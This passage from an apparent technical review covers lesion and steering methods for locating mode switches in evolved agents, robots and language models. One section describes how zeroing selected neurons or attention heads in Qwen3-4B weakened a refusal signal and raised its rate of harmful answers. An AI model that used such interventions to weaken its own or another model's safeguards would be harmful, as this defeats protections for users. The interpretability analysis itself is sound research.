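Without a position sensor, the neuron's activity depended on how long ago the agent had last eaten. It went silent immediately after a meal, and the chance that it was on again rose over the following steps. Because food is clustered, an agent that has just eaten is probably in the food zone, so a record of recent meals also indicates where the agent is. A probe trained to detect whether the agent was in the food zone could therefore have done well on agents with and without the sensor. Clamping also gave the same result in both, because it shows what a neuron controls but not what normally drives it.

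Even in agents with the sensor, the map varied with the agent's heading as well as its location. Its quiet area stretched further east when the agent faced east, and further north when it faced north. An agent walking out of the food zone therefore stayed in grazing mode a little longer, which made it more likely to turn back.

### How the neuron switches the network

In agents without a position sensor, the command neuron has a connection to itself strong enough to keep it on once it fires. Eating sends it a burst of inhibition that shuts it off. The other neurons then send it a fluctuating input whose average is about one standard deviation below its threshold. Eventually a fluctuation crosses the threshold, the neuron fires, and its self-connection holds it on again. The fluctuations come from the scattered items and the random readings of the smell probe, since the network's own rules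 contain no randomness.

The quiet periods after a meal averaged 4.74 steps. A simple model, in which the neuron cannot restart for one step and then restarts with probability 0.26 at each later step, predicts 1 + 1/0.26 = 4.85 steps. The real rate isn't constant, because the neuron is much more likely to restart when the agent senses a wall. Aharonov-Barki and colleagues therefore replaced the neuron with a second model, which restarts with probability p at walls and q elsewhere, and ran the rest of the network as usual. With the best settings, p = 0.8 and q = 0.1, the agent scored 0.39, compared with 0.42 for the best evolved agent. This is stronger evidence than holding the neuron on or off, because the model reproduces the normal alternation between modes. Nearly all of the neuron's useful behaviour consists of switching off at a meal and then restarting at random, with a higher probability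 at walls.

The noise is part of the mechanism. When Aharonov-Barki and colleagues removed all the poison, the agents did 10% worse, even though poison can only lower their score. Without poison, the neuron's activity no longer rose steadily with the time since the last meal.

They also worked out how the neuron affects behaviour in one agent with an especially simple network. To a first approximation, the summed input to output unit i is

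hᵢ = (input from the sensors)ᵢ + (feedback from the output units)ᵢ + bᵢ + c·wᵢ

where bᵢ is a constant, wᵢ is the weight from the command neuron, and c is 1 when that neuron is on and 0 when it is off. The neuron therefore adds a fixed amount to each output unit's input whatever the agent is sensing. This can still change how the agent responds to the same item, because the output units have thresholds. Suppose a turning unit fires when its summed input exceeds 0.5, an item to one side adds 1, and the command neuron's weight is −1. With the command neuron off, the item makes the agent turn. With it on, the sum is 0 and the agent walks past. The interaction is (0 − 0) − (1 − 0) = −1, so the neuron is a gate when the output is behaviour, even though its effect on the summed input is purely additive.

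The command neuron also maintains exploration through its self-connection. The evidence for this is the strength of that connection and the neuron's activity over time. Clamping alone could not have established it, because a neuron that an experimenter holds on no longer depends on its own feedback. A meal triggers grazing, but exploration has no dedicated trigger and starts after a chance rise in the combined input from the other neurons. The output units and their direct connections from the sensors execute both modes. Those connections also distinguish food from poison, and this ability survived every manipulation of the neurons between the sensors and the output units.

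Even networks this small need not have a single switch neuron. When the food zone was in the middle of the arena, agents evolved to explore along diagonals, and they too appeared to switch between modes. Aharonov-Barki and colleagues found no single neuron responsible for the change and suspected that several neurons together controlled it.

### What single lesions miss

Aharonov-Barki and colleagues also clamped neurons in the agent with the simple network. They held each neuron between the sensors and the outputs at its average activity, one at a time. Only clamping the command neuron had a marked effect on the score. This test does not reveal the other neurons' roles. Their combined fluctuations restart exploration, and most of them also supply a steady input that other neurons depend on. Clamping one neuron presumably leaves enough fluctuation in the rest to restart exploration. It also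 preserves the steady input, because the neuron is held at its average.

*Who Does What?* (Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin, NeurIPS 2000) describes a ten-neuron network built to contain traps of this kind. Six neurons are active by themselves, and the activity of neuron 10 is the measure of the network's performance. Neurons 4, 5 and 6 interact redundantly, so losing any one of them makes no difference. Neurons 2 and 3 together change how neuron 8 responds to its input, and neuron 10 feeds back into the network. Neuron 9's activity correlates with performance but doesn't affect it.

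Two standard methods gave misleading results. Correlating each neuron's activity with performance wrongly indicated that neuron 9 made a large contribution. Removing neurons one at a time corrected that error but missed neurons 4, 5 and 6. A third method removed several neurons at once, in many different combinations, and fitted a model to the results.

In the fitted model, a list m records which neurons are intact (1) and which are missing (0), and P(m) is the performance that remains, as a fraction of the intact network's. Each neuron i has a contribution cᵢ, and the absolute values of the contributions add up to 1. The prediction is

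P(m) ≈ f(m·c)

so the model adds up the contributions of the intact neurons and passes the sum through a function f that never decreases. It starts with random contributions and finds the best f for them, then adjusts the contributions to suit that f, and repeats the two steps until the squared error stops falling.

The function f lets the model represent redundancy. If two interchangeable neurons each contribute 1/2, with f(0) = 0 and f(1/2) = f(1) = 1, removing one has no effect, but removing both reduces f from 1 to 0. If both neurons are necessary, the contributions stay the same but f(1/2) = 0.

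Aharonov-Barki and colleagues fitted their method to 64 of the ten-neuron network's 1,024 possible lesion patterns, choosing patterns that removed either a few neurons or nearly all of them. The method identified every neuron that mattered, including the three redundant ones and the weak feedback from neuron 10. On 230 test patterns, its predictions correlated with the true performance at 0.9978.

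They then applied it to three of the evolved foragers and predicted performance under 100 mixed lesion patterns per agent, with correlations of 0.9999, 0.9922 and 0.9967. The command neuron contributed heavily in all three. The method also revealed, as clamping had not, that feedback from the motor units contributed almost nothing in the agent with a position sensor but mattered a good deal in the two agents that relied on memory. That makes sense if the inhibition that shuts off the command neuron comes from the motor act of eating.

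The standard deviation of the contributions, divided by its largest possible value, also measures how concentrated a task is. The score is 1 if one neuron does everything and 0 if all contribute equally. A network of ten neurons would score 0.67 if two contributed equally and the other eight contributed nothing. The three foragers scored 0.56, 0.35 and 0.47. One neuron can therefore set a network's mode while the task as a whole is spread over several others.

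In *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis* (2003), Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues developed the approach further on evolved agents and extended it to individual connections. It predicted the effects of multiple lesions significantly better than predictions based on single lesions did. They concluded that studying even simple nervous systems requires lesioning several elements at once.

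The model cannot describe some simple networks. Suppose a network works if neurons A and B are both intact, or if C and D are both intact, and otherwise fails. It works with only A and B but fails with only A and C, so B must have a larger contribution than C. It also works with only C and D but fails with only B and D, so C must have a larger contribution than B. No set of contributions can satisfy both conditions, and performing more lesions would not help. Two parallel routes of two steps each are not an unusual arrangement, so it is worth checking that the model fits test lesions well before trusting the contributions.

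### Shapley values

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, avoids this problem because it requires no assumptions about how units combine. Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004) applied it to lesion data in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*. The players are the network's units, and the payoff v(S) is performance when only the units in the set S are intact.

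To calculate the value, start with every unit removed and put them back one by one in some order. Each unit gets credit for the change in performance when it returns. Its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders, which for n units is

φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ_R [v(Sᵢ(R) ∪ {i}) − v(Sᵢ(R))]

where R is an order and Sᵢ(R) is the set of units that return before unit i.

Take two redundant units, A and B, and a bystander, C. Performance is 1 if either A or B is intact and 0 otherwise. Removing one unit at a time never changes the performance, so single lesions give all three units a score of 0. The Shapley calculation uses six orders:

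| Order of return | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The values now separate the redundant pair from the bystander, but they don't show that the pair is redundant. If the network needed both A and B, whichever returned second would get the credit, and the averages would again be 1/2, 1/2 and 0. Single lesions distinguish the two cases, because they would give 1, 1 and 0 if both A and B were needed. It is therefore best to report the single-lesion results alongside the averages.

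A Shapley value can also be negative. *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* (Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues, 2005) reanalysed experiments in which a laser had destroyed sensory neurons in the worm *C. elegans*. One pair of neurons, ASH, had a negative value for movement towards chemicals that attract the worm, so on average the worm did better without it. For three of the four attractants, the pair with the largest positive value, ASE, contributed less when ASH was intact. One would expect this interaction if two components push towards opposing behaviours.

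A full calculation quickly becomes impractical as the number of units grows, because it needs the performance under every combination of intact and missing units. For n units there are 2ⁿ combinations, which is 1,024 for ten units, about a million for 20, and about 10⁷⁷ for 256 units. Kaufman and colleagues had results for 31 of the 256 combinations of the worm's eight neuron pairs and trained a regression model to fill in the rest. In tests on held-out experiments, the model explained 65 to 80% of the variation, depending on the attractant. The averaging in the full calculation cancels some of the model's errors, provided they aren't consistently too high or too low.

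A more direct solution is to sample orders at random and average over those. Each order takes at most n + 1 measurements, so for a fixed number of orders, the total grows in proportion to the number of units instead of doubling with each one. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders. Unit A's credit is 1 in half the orders and 0 in the other half, which gives a standard deviation of 0.5, so averaging over 100 random orders gives a standard error of 0.05. For a network of 256 units, 100 orders take about 26,000 measurements, and each measurement is a full test of the network's behaviour. A unit that matters only in rare combinations needs many more orders, since it will get no credit in most of them.

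### Random groups in a walking robot

*Neural dynamics of robust legged robots* shows how random sampling can find a group of neurons that matter together. Rush, Heckman and colleagues (2024) trained a controller for a simulated four-legged robot and studied how the robot recovers from a sideways push of 3.5 times its body weight. When the push came at a particular point in its stride, the intact robot stayed on its feet in essentially every trial. A recovery is too brief to count as a mode in this report, but the same search would work for modes.

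The controller includes a recurrent layer with 128 memory cells. Rush and colleagues ran 400 trials, each with a different random group of eight cells clamped at their average activity during normal walking. They then added another random eight to each group and repeated the trials until all 128 cells were clamped, for a total of 6,400 trials. For each cell, they calculated how often the robot recovered when that cell was among those clamped. Seven cells had distinctly low recovery rates. Clamping those seven together reduced recovery from 100% to 3%, while random groups did comparable damage only when they included nearly all the cells. Testing every possible set of seven would have been impractical because there are about 94 billion.

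Rush and colleagues had also ranked the cells by gradients, which measure how much a small change in a cell's activity would alter the output. The output they used was the motor command to the right hind hip, because the robot catches itself by swinging that leg out. This ranking picked out only two of the seven cells. The other five don't drive the hip movement strongly, but the robot falls without them. A ranking by effect on one executor can easily miss components that contribute in other ways.

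The lesions lasted from before the push until the end of the response, so they do not distinguish cells that start the recovery from cells that carry it out. They do show that the recurrent units matter more for recovery than for walking. With all of these units clamped, the robot still walked, but at 1.6 metres per second instead of 2.

Testing under more than one condition was essential. When Rush and colleagues held the robot's reading of its sideways roll speed at zero, its ordinary walking did not visibly change, but it recovered from a push in only 12% of trials.

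### What to put in place of the missing activity

The result of a lesion can depend on what replaces the unit's activity. Zero is the simplest choice, but it can itself be a signal. When Rush and colleagues set the robot's reading of its forward speed to zero, the robot walked faster and faster until it fell. A reading of zero meant the robot was standing still, so the controller kept pushing it forward.

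Replacing a unit's activity with its average avoids this problem when the unit normally stays close to that average. It removes the unit's variation but keeps its constant contribution. This makes it a good test of whether the variation matters, but it misses components that act through a steady input, like many of the neurons in the foragers.

The average can also be a value the unit never takes, as with M in the toy network. The foragers' command neuron is likewise always 0 or 1. Clamping it at its average lowers the score, which shows that the neuron matters, but part of the drop may come from a state that belongs to neither exploration nor grazing. Holding the neuron fully on or fully off is a better test of what it does.

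Resampling replaces the unit's activity with a value recorded at a random moment or in a randomly chosen run. The unit really takes these values, but they are unrelated to the current input. Zero, the average and resampled values can have different effects. Suppose a unit outputs 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, and the next unit fires when its input exceeds 0.6. If zero or the average, 0.5, replaces the first unit's activity, the second unit never fires. With resampled values, it fires half the time, as it normally would, but regardless of the current input. If the threshold were 0.4, the average would make it fire all the time.

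Resampling raises a different problem when the unit holds a mode. Drawing a new value for the command neuron at every step would make the agent keep switching between exploring and grazing, so the experiment would test the loss of persistence as well as information. Keeping one drawn value for the whole run would leave the agent in a single, randomly chosen mode. Resampled activity may also be inconsistent with the rest of the network, whose other units still reflect the original mode. An effect that appears under all three replacements is more convincing than one that depends on which replacement is used.

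### Redundancy in larger networks

How well redundancy hides a component depends partly on how the network was trained. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, trained small networks with 200 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits, some with a penalty on large weights and some without. Removing the 40 neurons with the highest Shapley values reduced accuracy to chance in the networks with the penalty, but only to 50% in those without it, because they relied on more neurons. Large weights weren't a reliable sign of importance. In networks with no penalty and just enough neurons for the task, a neuron's contribution barely correlated with the size of its weights.

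Dixit and colleagues applied the same analysis to Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts language model. Each of its 32 layers contains eight alternative blocks called experts, 256 in all, and a router sends each token to a few of the experts in each layer. The researchers estimated each expert's contribution to arithmetic, identifying languages and naming capital cities.

They then tested the ranking on a different task, school mathematics problems, which the intact model solves about 65% of the time. Removing the 70 experts that had contributed least to arithmetic lowered accuracy by 14%. Removing a single top expert lowered it by about as much, and removing the top 40 reduced it to zero. Removing the least useful expert slightly improved accuracy. A researcher who removed one expert at random would therefore probably have seen little or no effect, and could have wrongly concluded that the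 model has no critical parts.

One expert in the first layer was important in all three kinds of task. Removing it lowered average accuracy by 16%, from 87.8%, while removing the other seven experts in that layer made no significant difference. This expert is necessary for much of what the model does, but that doesn't make it a switch, because any mode that depends on ordinary language processing would work less well without it. To show that a component is specific to one mode, a researcher also has to lesion it in other modes and on unrelated tasks.

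### Random controls in language models

Removing any sizeable group of units can damage a language model, so the effect of removing a chosen group means little without a comparison. The usual control is to remove a random group of the same size, and many random groups are better than one. With 99 random groups, a chosen group that was no different from them would have a larger effect than all 99 only 1 time in 100.

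Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, used size-matched random lesions to test whether damage to a language model can imitate aphasia, the loss of language after a brain injury. They studied OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 1,024 experts across 16 layers, and OLMo, a related model without experts. They fine-tuned copies of each model on speech from people with either Broca's aphasia, in which speech is effortful and ungrammatical, or Wernicke's aphasia, in which it is fluent but makes little sense. They ranked the components by how strongly the fine-tuning involved them, lesioned increasing numbers of the top-ranked ones, and scored the damaged models with a text version of a clinical test.

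Some lesions set a component's output to zero. Others replaced its weights with random numbers, so the component stayed active but no longer performed its learned computation. With both methods, lesions of the selected components produced more systematic, aphasia-like declines than random lesions did.

The random control may be less demanding in the mixture-of-experts model. The router uses only eight of the 64 experts in a layer for each token, and the control matches the number of experts but not how often the model uses them, so a random expert may be one the model hardly uses during the test. Wang and colleagues acknowledge a related uncertainty, that the apparent localisation could partly reflect the routing. The lesions also impair language without producing another organised behaviour. Among the roles defined earlier, that fits damage to executors better than the loss of a gate, which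 would let the old response return.

*When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a test closer to mode switching. The language model Qwen3-4B can be set either to write out its reasoning before it answers or to leave the reasoning empty, so the same harmful requests can be given to it in both settings. It gave harmful answers to 22.94% of them with reasoning on and 15.39% with reasoning off.

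Yan and colleagues looked for attention heads that might explain the difference by noting where each head placed most of its attention as the model began its answer. With reasoning switched off, certain heads shifted their attention to the empty space between the two markers that normally enclose the reasoning. They removed the output of these heads and, as a control, that of the same number of randomly chosen heads in each layer. Matching the heads by layer is useful because the damage from removing a head can depend on its depth, and later layers sometimes compensate for a missing part. The signal associated with refusal in the empty space fell further after removing the targeted heads than after removing the random ones.

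Yan and colleagues describe this as a reduction in refusal rates, but they plot a probe score, which measures how many of the model's internal states lie on the refusal side of a direction that separates refused from fulfilled requests. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the selected heads feed a signal that encodes refusal. Showing that they help cause refusal would require counting refusals after the lesion. The control, which removes random heads, also doesn't match how strongly the selected heads attend to the empty space. They do so strongly by definition, so removing them may alter the activity there more than removing random heads would, whatever information they carry.

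A second experiment in the same paper did measure behaviour. Yan and colleagues selected neurons that were more active on harmful requests reworded to make refusal certain than on the original requests. Setting these neurons to zero raised the rate of harmful answers by an average of 13.26%, while zeroing the same number of random neurons lowered it by 2.19%. The selected neurons clearly affect whether the model gives a harmful answer, but they are not specific to refusal, because zeroing them also reduced accuracy on mathematics by 18.19%, compared with 7.32% for random neurons. Some of the extra harmful answers could come from a more general impairment that zeroing the same number of random neurons does not reproduce.

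## Forcing a mode by adding activity

Silencing a component can show that a mode depends on it. To test whether the component can also cause the mode, a researcher has to add its activity when the network would not have produced it. In language models, researchers usually do this by steering. Backtracking is a good test case. A model backtracks when it abandons its current approach to a problem, often with the word "Wait", and tries another.

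### From two averages to a dose-response curve

Steering usually starts with a difference in means, v, which is one layer's average activity in passages that show the behaviour minus its average in passages that don't.

The researcher then lets the model write new text and adds a multiple of v to the residual stream at that layer:

a → a + αv

The later layers process the altered activity as if the earlier layers had produced it. The multiplier α is the dose. A negative dose pushes the network away from the behaviour. Measuring the behaviour at many doses gives a dose-response curve.

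A curve that starts almost flat and then rises steeply is poor evidence that the network has a threshold, because the same shape appears when each unit of dose adds the same amount to the logit. Suppose the logit of backtracking starts at −4, each unit of dose adds 1 to it, and the only alternative is to carry on. The probability of backtracking is then 2% with no steering, 12% at a dose of 2, 50% at 4 and 88% at 6.

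If the behaviour increases with the dose, v can cause it under the conditions tested. The network may still not use v this way, because its earlier layers may never change v by that much or at the right moment. The result also doesn't show whether v is a trigger, a maintainer or an executor, since forcing any of these can produce the behaviour.

Steering at every token makes these roles especially hard to separate. If a researcher holds A, the toy network's approach unit, at 1 before any food arrives, the agent steps forward when the light is off and stands still when it is on, because W then cancels A. Holding M on instead makes the agent step forward only when there is a light to approach. A forced executor produces the movement without its normal dependence on the input, so it helps to check how the forced behaviour responds to inputs as well as how often it occurs.

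### Steering the distilled models

In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) steered three small models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate the written reasoning of its much larger R1 model. They collected reasoning on 500 tasks and had another language model, GPT-4o, label each passage. They computed directions for four behaviours: backtracking, expressing uncertainty, testing examples and recalling knowledge. Each direction was the average activity in passages with the behaviour minus the average over the whole dataset.

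To choose a layer, they used gradients to estimate how much each candidate direction would change the model's next-token predictions. They ignored early layers where the directions mostly resembled the codes for individual words. The estimates peaked in the middle layers.

On 50 unseen tasks, adding the backtracking direction increased the share of text that showed backtracking, and subtracting it reduced that share. Adding and subtracting the directions for uncertainty and example testing also raised and lowered those behaviours. Finding both effects is more convincing than finding an increase alone, which a general disturbance might cause. But the recordings covered the token before each labelled passage and up to ten tokens of the passage itself, so the backtracking direction may combine activity that starts backtracking with activity that produces the backtracking text.

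In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) computed directions from the activity of the 8-billion-parameter distilled Llama model 8 to 13 tokens before it began backtracking, usually around the start of the previous sentence. Adding these directions induced more backtracking than adding directions computed from the backtracking itself.

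They also computed a direction from Llama-3.1-8B, the base model DeepSeek used to make the distilled model. They used the same reasoning text for both models, and the two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Adding either direction to the distilled model at layer 10 raised the share of words such as "wait" by a similar amount. Adding either one to the base model did not make it backtrack.

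Adding the same direction is thus enough to cause backtracking in one network but not in the other, so the difference must lie in the later layers or in the other activity that the direction combines with. Ward and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning repurposed a signal that the base model already had. They don't know what the signal means in the base model, and they tested only this pair of models.

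The direction is not a complete switch in the distilled model either. It is present through much of the model's ordinary reasoning, sometimes when the model isn't backtracking, and it is sometimes absent when the model does backtrack. Adding small amounts of it had little effect, which Ward and colleagues take as a hint that several signals combine to cause backtracking. They may be right, but a single signal would produce the same curve in the logit example above.

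### Forced words and forced reasoning

Ward and colleagues tested whether these results could be explained by the direction only making the model write "Wait". They multiplied the direction by the matrix that turns the final residual stream into logits, a method called the logit lens. The direction from the base model's layer 10 did not noticeably raise the logits of "wait" or "but". Directions from later layers did, yet were worse at inducing backtracking.

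Like direct attribution, the check covers only the direct path to the output. Later layers could still turn the direction into nothing more than a higher score for "Wait". Ruling that out requires reading what the model writes after "Wait".

Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, show how misleading the word "wait" can be. They split the activity of the same distilled model into 32,768 features and estimated how much each one raised or lowered the probability of "wait". They then steered the model with the top 50 and bottom 50 features by this estimate, at ten strengths, while it looked for three prime numbers that add up to 100.

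Many of the features that promote "wait" produced only strings such as "WaitWait...". Troitskii and colleagues guess that these features contribute to the word itself, which would make them executors. Some features that lower the probability of "wait" had more interesting effects, such as sending the model back to its initial approach or making it express uncertainty. A search for the features that most strongly promote "wait" would have ranked the executors highest.

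The examples come from one problem, but Troitskii and colleagues also tested four features on 100 mathematics problems. All four made the reasoning longer, by 21 to 45%. Accuracy stayed close to its normal 81% with three of them and fell to 61% with the fourth, so longer reasoning is not necessarily useful.

In a language model, unlike the toy network, forcing even an executor can start a mode, because each word the model writes becomes part of its input. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reports that changing only the opening word of the reasoning, for example to "Let" or "To", can change the structure, length and accuracy of what follows. For a direction that makes the model write "Wait", the control is to insert the word by hand, without steering, and compare the results. The reverse test is to steer while preventing the model from writing the word. If the model still changes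 its approach, steering does more than make it write "Wait".

Counting words also exaggerates the effect of steering. When Ward and colleagues checked their word count against GPT-4o's labels, GPT-4o had labelled 63% of the sentences containing "wait" as backtracking without steering, but only 48% at the highest dose. After allowing for the backtracking that the word count missed, an apparent tripling would be a rise by a factor of about 2.3. Ward and colleagues accepted more of the sentences when they read them themselves, judging about 83% of those the word count picked out to be backtracking. *Oops, Wait* (2026) reports that "wait" usually introduces a new line of thought before the probability of the answer jumps, whereas afterwards the model is mostly double-checking a solution it has already reached.

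A direction could also reduce backtracking just by making the model write less. *ReflCtrl* (2025) checks for this by counting reflective text and other reasoning text separately. Steering against reflection, which includes backtracking, was only partly selective in two distilled models, cutting reflective text by 75 to 85% and other reasoning text by 34 to 44%.

### Learning how and learning when

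Ward and colleagues' result raises the question of what reasoning training adds to a base model. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, propose that the base model already has the skills and that training teaches it when to use them. In this report's terms, the base model would have the executors and training would supply the triggers.

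To test this, they built a hybrid in which the base model writes the text while the reasoning model runs alongside it. Wherever the two would choose different next tokens, a classifier uses the reasoning model's activity to pick one of 5 to 15 directions to add to the base model's activity. The hybrid is scored by the share of the accuracy gap between the two models that it closes.

The results depended on how the reasoning model had been trained. For four models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, the hybrids closed about 76% of the gap. For four distilled models, Venhoff and colleagues report that the hybrids closed 11%, although the values they list for their three test sets average 8.5%. With the Llama pair that Ward and colleagues had studied, the hybrid solved 44.0% of school mathematics problems, compared with 45.6% for the base model alone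 and 94.3% for the reasoning model.

The title's claim therefore fits the models trained by reinforcement learning but not most of the distilled ones, as Venhoff and colleagues also conclude. Qwen2.5-32B gives the best comparison because it is the base of models of both kinds. On the same school problems, steering raised its accuracy from about 69% to 95.5% when the partner model was trained by reinforcement learning, and to 78.4% when the partner was distilled. The lower score could mean that distillation creates new skills, or that the search failed to find directions for skills the base model already has.

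Venhoff and colleagues also randomized parts of the method in two of the successful pairs, where the full hybrids closed about 77% of the gap. With random directions of the same length, the hybrids did worse than the base models. With the right directions but randomly chosen categories, they closed 20 to 28% of the gap. Steering at random moments eliminated the gain in the smaller pair but still closed 28% of the gap in the larger one, so part of the larger pair's gain does not depend on timing.

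The word "when" may also be too strong, because the reasoning model takes part at every token. Venhoff and colleagues trained the directions to make the base model predict the reasoning model's next token, so each intervention can pass on some of what the reasoning model would write. They reply that a few directions, applied to 5 to 12% of tokens, can't carry enough information to generate correct answers. So the steering probably doesn't spell out solutions word by word. But choosing among 15 directions at each of 50 tokens can convey up to 195 bits, which is plenty to indicate which approach to take. The experiment is good evidence that these base models can do much of the reasoning when another model guides them, but weaker evidence that timing is all they lack.

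### Unrelated directions with the same effect

Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, found two nearly unrelated directions that both control backtracking. They studied three 32-billion-parameter models at moments when the model had just proposed an answer and could either stop or reconsider. The commitment direction is the average activity at final proposals minus the average at earlier ones. To find the confidence direction, they asked the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 9 after each proposal, then subtracted the average activity for low ratings from the average for high ratings.

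The cosine between the two directions averaged 0.028 in the layers that mattered. Even so, they had similar effects on the probability that the next word would be one such as "Wait" or "But":

| Model | Commitment subtracted | Commitment added | Confidence subtracted | Confidence added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | +0.26 | −0.30 | +0.36 | −0.22 |
| Qwen 3 32B | +0.40 | −0.24 | +0.42 | −0.22 |
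| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | +0.43 | −0.38 | +0.40 | −0.34 |

Adding a small amount α of a direction v to the network's activity changes an output score by about α(g·v), where g lists how sensitive the score is to each unit. With two units and g = (1, 1), the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but both raise the score by α. With thousands of units, a great many directions will do the same, so finding one that works does not identify the variable the network itself uses.

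Further tests can distinguish such directions. Steering with the confidence direction moved the model's stated confidence over a range of 4.3 to 6.1 points, compared with 0.6 to 1.2 points for the commitment direction. In Olmo, the logit lens linked the confidence direction to words such as "flawless" and "questionable", and the commitment direction to "However" and "But". The confidence direction affected backtracking most in the middle layers, while the commitment direction still had an effect in the last layers. These results suggest that confidence acts earlier and that commitment is closer to the executors. A more direct test would add the confidence direction while clamping the strength of the commitment direction in later layers. If the effect on backtracking disappeared, confidence would have to act through commitment, just as D acts through M in the toy network.

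It is less clear whether the models normally rely on the confidence direction. Without steering, its strength correlated with commitment at 0.49 in Olmo and 0.64 in Qwen, but at 0.00 in the distilled model, where steering worked just as well. Its strength did correlate with the probability of a backtracking word in all three models. Cheng and colleagues do not claim that the models use the direction as much as steering does.

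They also compared steering with inserted text. When the model was about to backtrack from a proposal, inserting a confident sentence ended the reasoning more often than steering did. A neutral sentence produced 39 to 67% of the confident sentence's effect, depending on the model, so experiments that insert text need a control as much as those that add activity.

A direction from a quite different setting also affects backtracking. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) used invented conversations in which a model tries to guess a hidden rule for rewriting paragraphs. They computed the direction by taking the model's activity after the point where a paragraph satisfied the rule and subtracting its activity before that point. In Qwen3-8B, adding this direction made backtracking less common on competition mathematics problems, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. Without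 steering, activity along the direction dropped sharply just before the model backtracked, which is consistent with the steering results.

Jiang and colleagues ruled out the possibility that steering upwards just promotes the word "yes". They asked the model whether its answer was correct and, separately, whether it was incorrect, and steering increased "yes" to one question and decreased it to the other. The same steering made the model write shorter code with fewer comments. The direction seems to represent how well things are going in general, and it affects several behaviours, including backtracking.

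### Replaying movements in a virtual rodent

Researchers forced activity in simulated animals some years before the backtracking studies. In *Deep Neuroethology of a Virtual Rodent*, Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues (2019) trained a network to control a simulated rat with 38 controllable joint movements. The rat had to jump over gaps, collect objects in a maze, climb out of a bowl and tap a ball twice, about 800 milliseconds apart. The network's recurrent core combines sight and body sense and learns to predict reward. Its policy layers turn the core's output and more direct sensory signals into movement.

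Merel and colleagues silenced units between the two taps by clamping them at their average activity. They chose the units whose activity changed most during a rear or a spinning jump, the movements that two trained networks used to reach the ball. Silencing policy units disrupted the movements more than silencing core units did. With 64 units of the final policy layer clamped, the rat could not perform its spinning jump properly. With core units clamped, it still jumped but sometimes missed the ball. The policy units therefore seem to carry out the movement, while the core helps to direct it at a target.

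They then tried to evoke spins by replaying activity. They averaged the time course of each unit's activity across natural spins and wrote the resulting sequence into the network at another moment. The rat sometimes spun, depending on its posture and what it was already doing. Replay worked more reliably in layers closer to the motor output. In the core, it rarely produced spins but occasionally set off dashes like those the rat makes when searching the maze.

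This dependence on state is an interaction, which suggests a gate between the forced units and the output. Some other variable seems to determine how much of the forced signal reaches the output, just as the light determines whether a pulse in G moves the toy agent.

The change could also happen in the body rather than through a gate in the network, because the same motor commands can produce a spin from one posture and a stumble from another. Comparing the motor commands would distinguish these cases. The scale of measurement also matters. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, steering against confidence lengthened the remaining reasoning by 2,511 tokens after an early proposal but by only 370 after a final one. The model is already close to stopping at a final proposal, and an equal push on the logit scale makes less difference when the probability of continuing is near zero.

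To find the gate, a researcher can force the same activity in a responsive and an unresponsive state and look for the earliest layer where its effects differ. The researcher can then repeat the forcing in the unresponsive state with a candidate component in that layer clamped at its value from the responsive state. If the forcing now produces the behaviour mode, that component controls whether the forced activity takes effect.

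### Redirecting a maze agent, and the problem of dose

In a maze game called Heist, an agent must collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to reach a gem. Researchers trained a small network on the game and then removed the locks, so the agent could go straight to any object. It still went to the blue key first 93% of the time. When they added 4.8 to every unit in the fourth layer, it went to the green key first 94% of the time. Subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key in 52% of trials. The agent could still find its way around the maze, so the intervention changed its target but left the components that carry out movement largely intact.

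The network's normal activity partly explains this. Strongly negative activity marks places that the agent still has to visit, and it fades as the agent collects the objects there. In one channel (a group of units that covers the whole maze), average activity rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over a game. Adding a constant therefore imitates a later stage of the game, when green would be the next target. This doesn't explain why subtracting a constant leads to red, the last key. In the second layer, adding 0.3 favoured red, so the effect depends on the layer as well as on the constant's size and sign.

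A large dose can put a network into a state it never normally reaches, where its behaviour is weak evidence about its ordinary mechanism. Venhoff and colleagues used a large dose, scaling each reasoning direction to the length of the model's average activity vector before adding it. Jiang and colleagues report their doses as a percentage of the average length of the residual stream, which makes the doses comparable but doesn't show whether they fall within the network's normal range. If that length is 100 and the strength of v usually varies with a standard deviation of 2, a dose of 10% is a shift of five standard deviations. It is better to measure how much v varies in unsteered runs and look for an effect within that range.

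Cheng and colleagues' confidence direction comes closer to this standard. They did not rescale it, so a dose of 1 is the difference between average activity at high and low confidence. Adding a tenth of that at every token shortened answers by 8 to 20% and lowered average accuracy by 0.4 to 2.3 points. Repeated additions can build up, however, so keeping each one small does not guarantee a normal state. At much larger doses the text degenerated and often reached the length limit without an answer, which would look like extra reasoning if only length were measured.

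The other essential control is to add random noise of the same size. Ward and colleagues found that random noise also made the distilled model write "Wait" more often, apparently while its text remained coherent. Their backtracking direction had a much larger effect, so noise cannot explain all of it. But part of a model's response to steering may come from the disturbance itself, so only the effect beyond that of random noise can be attributed to the direction.

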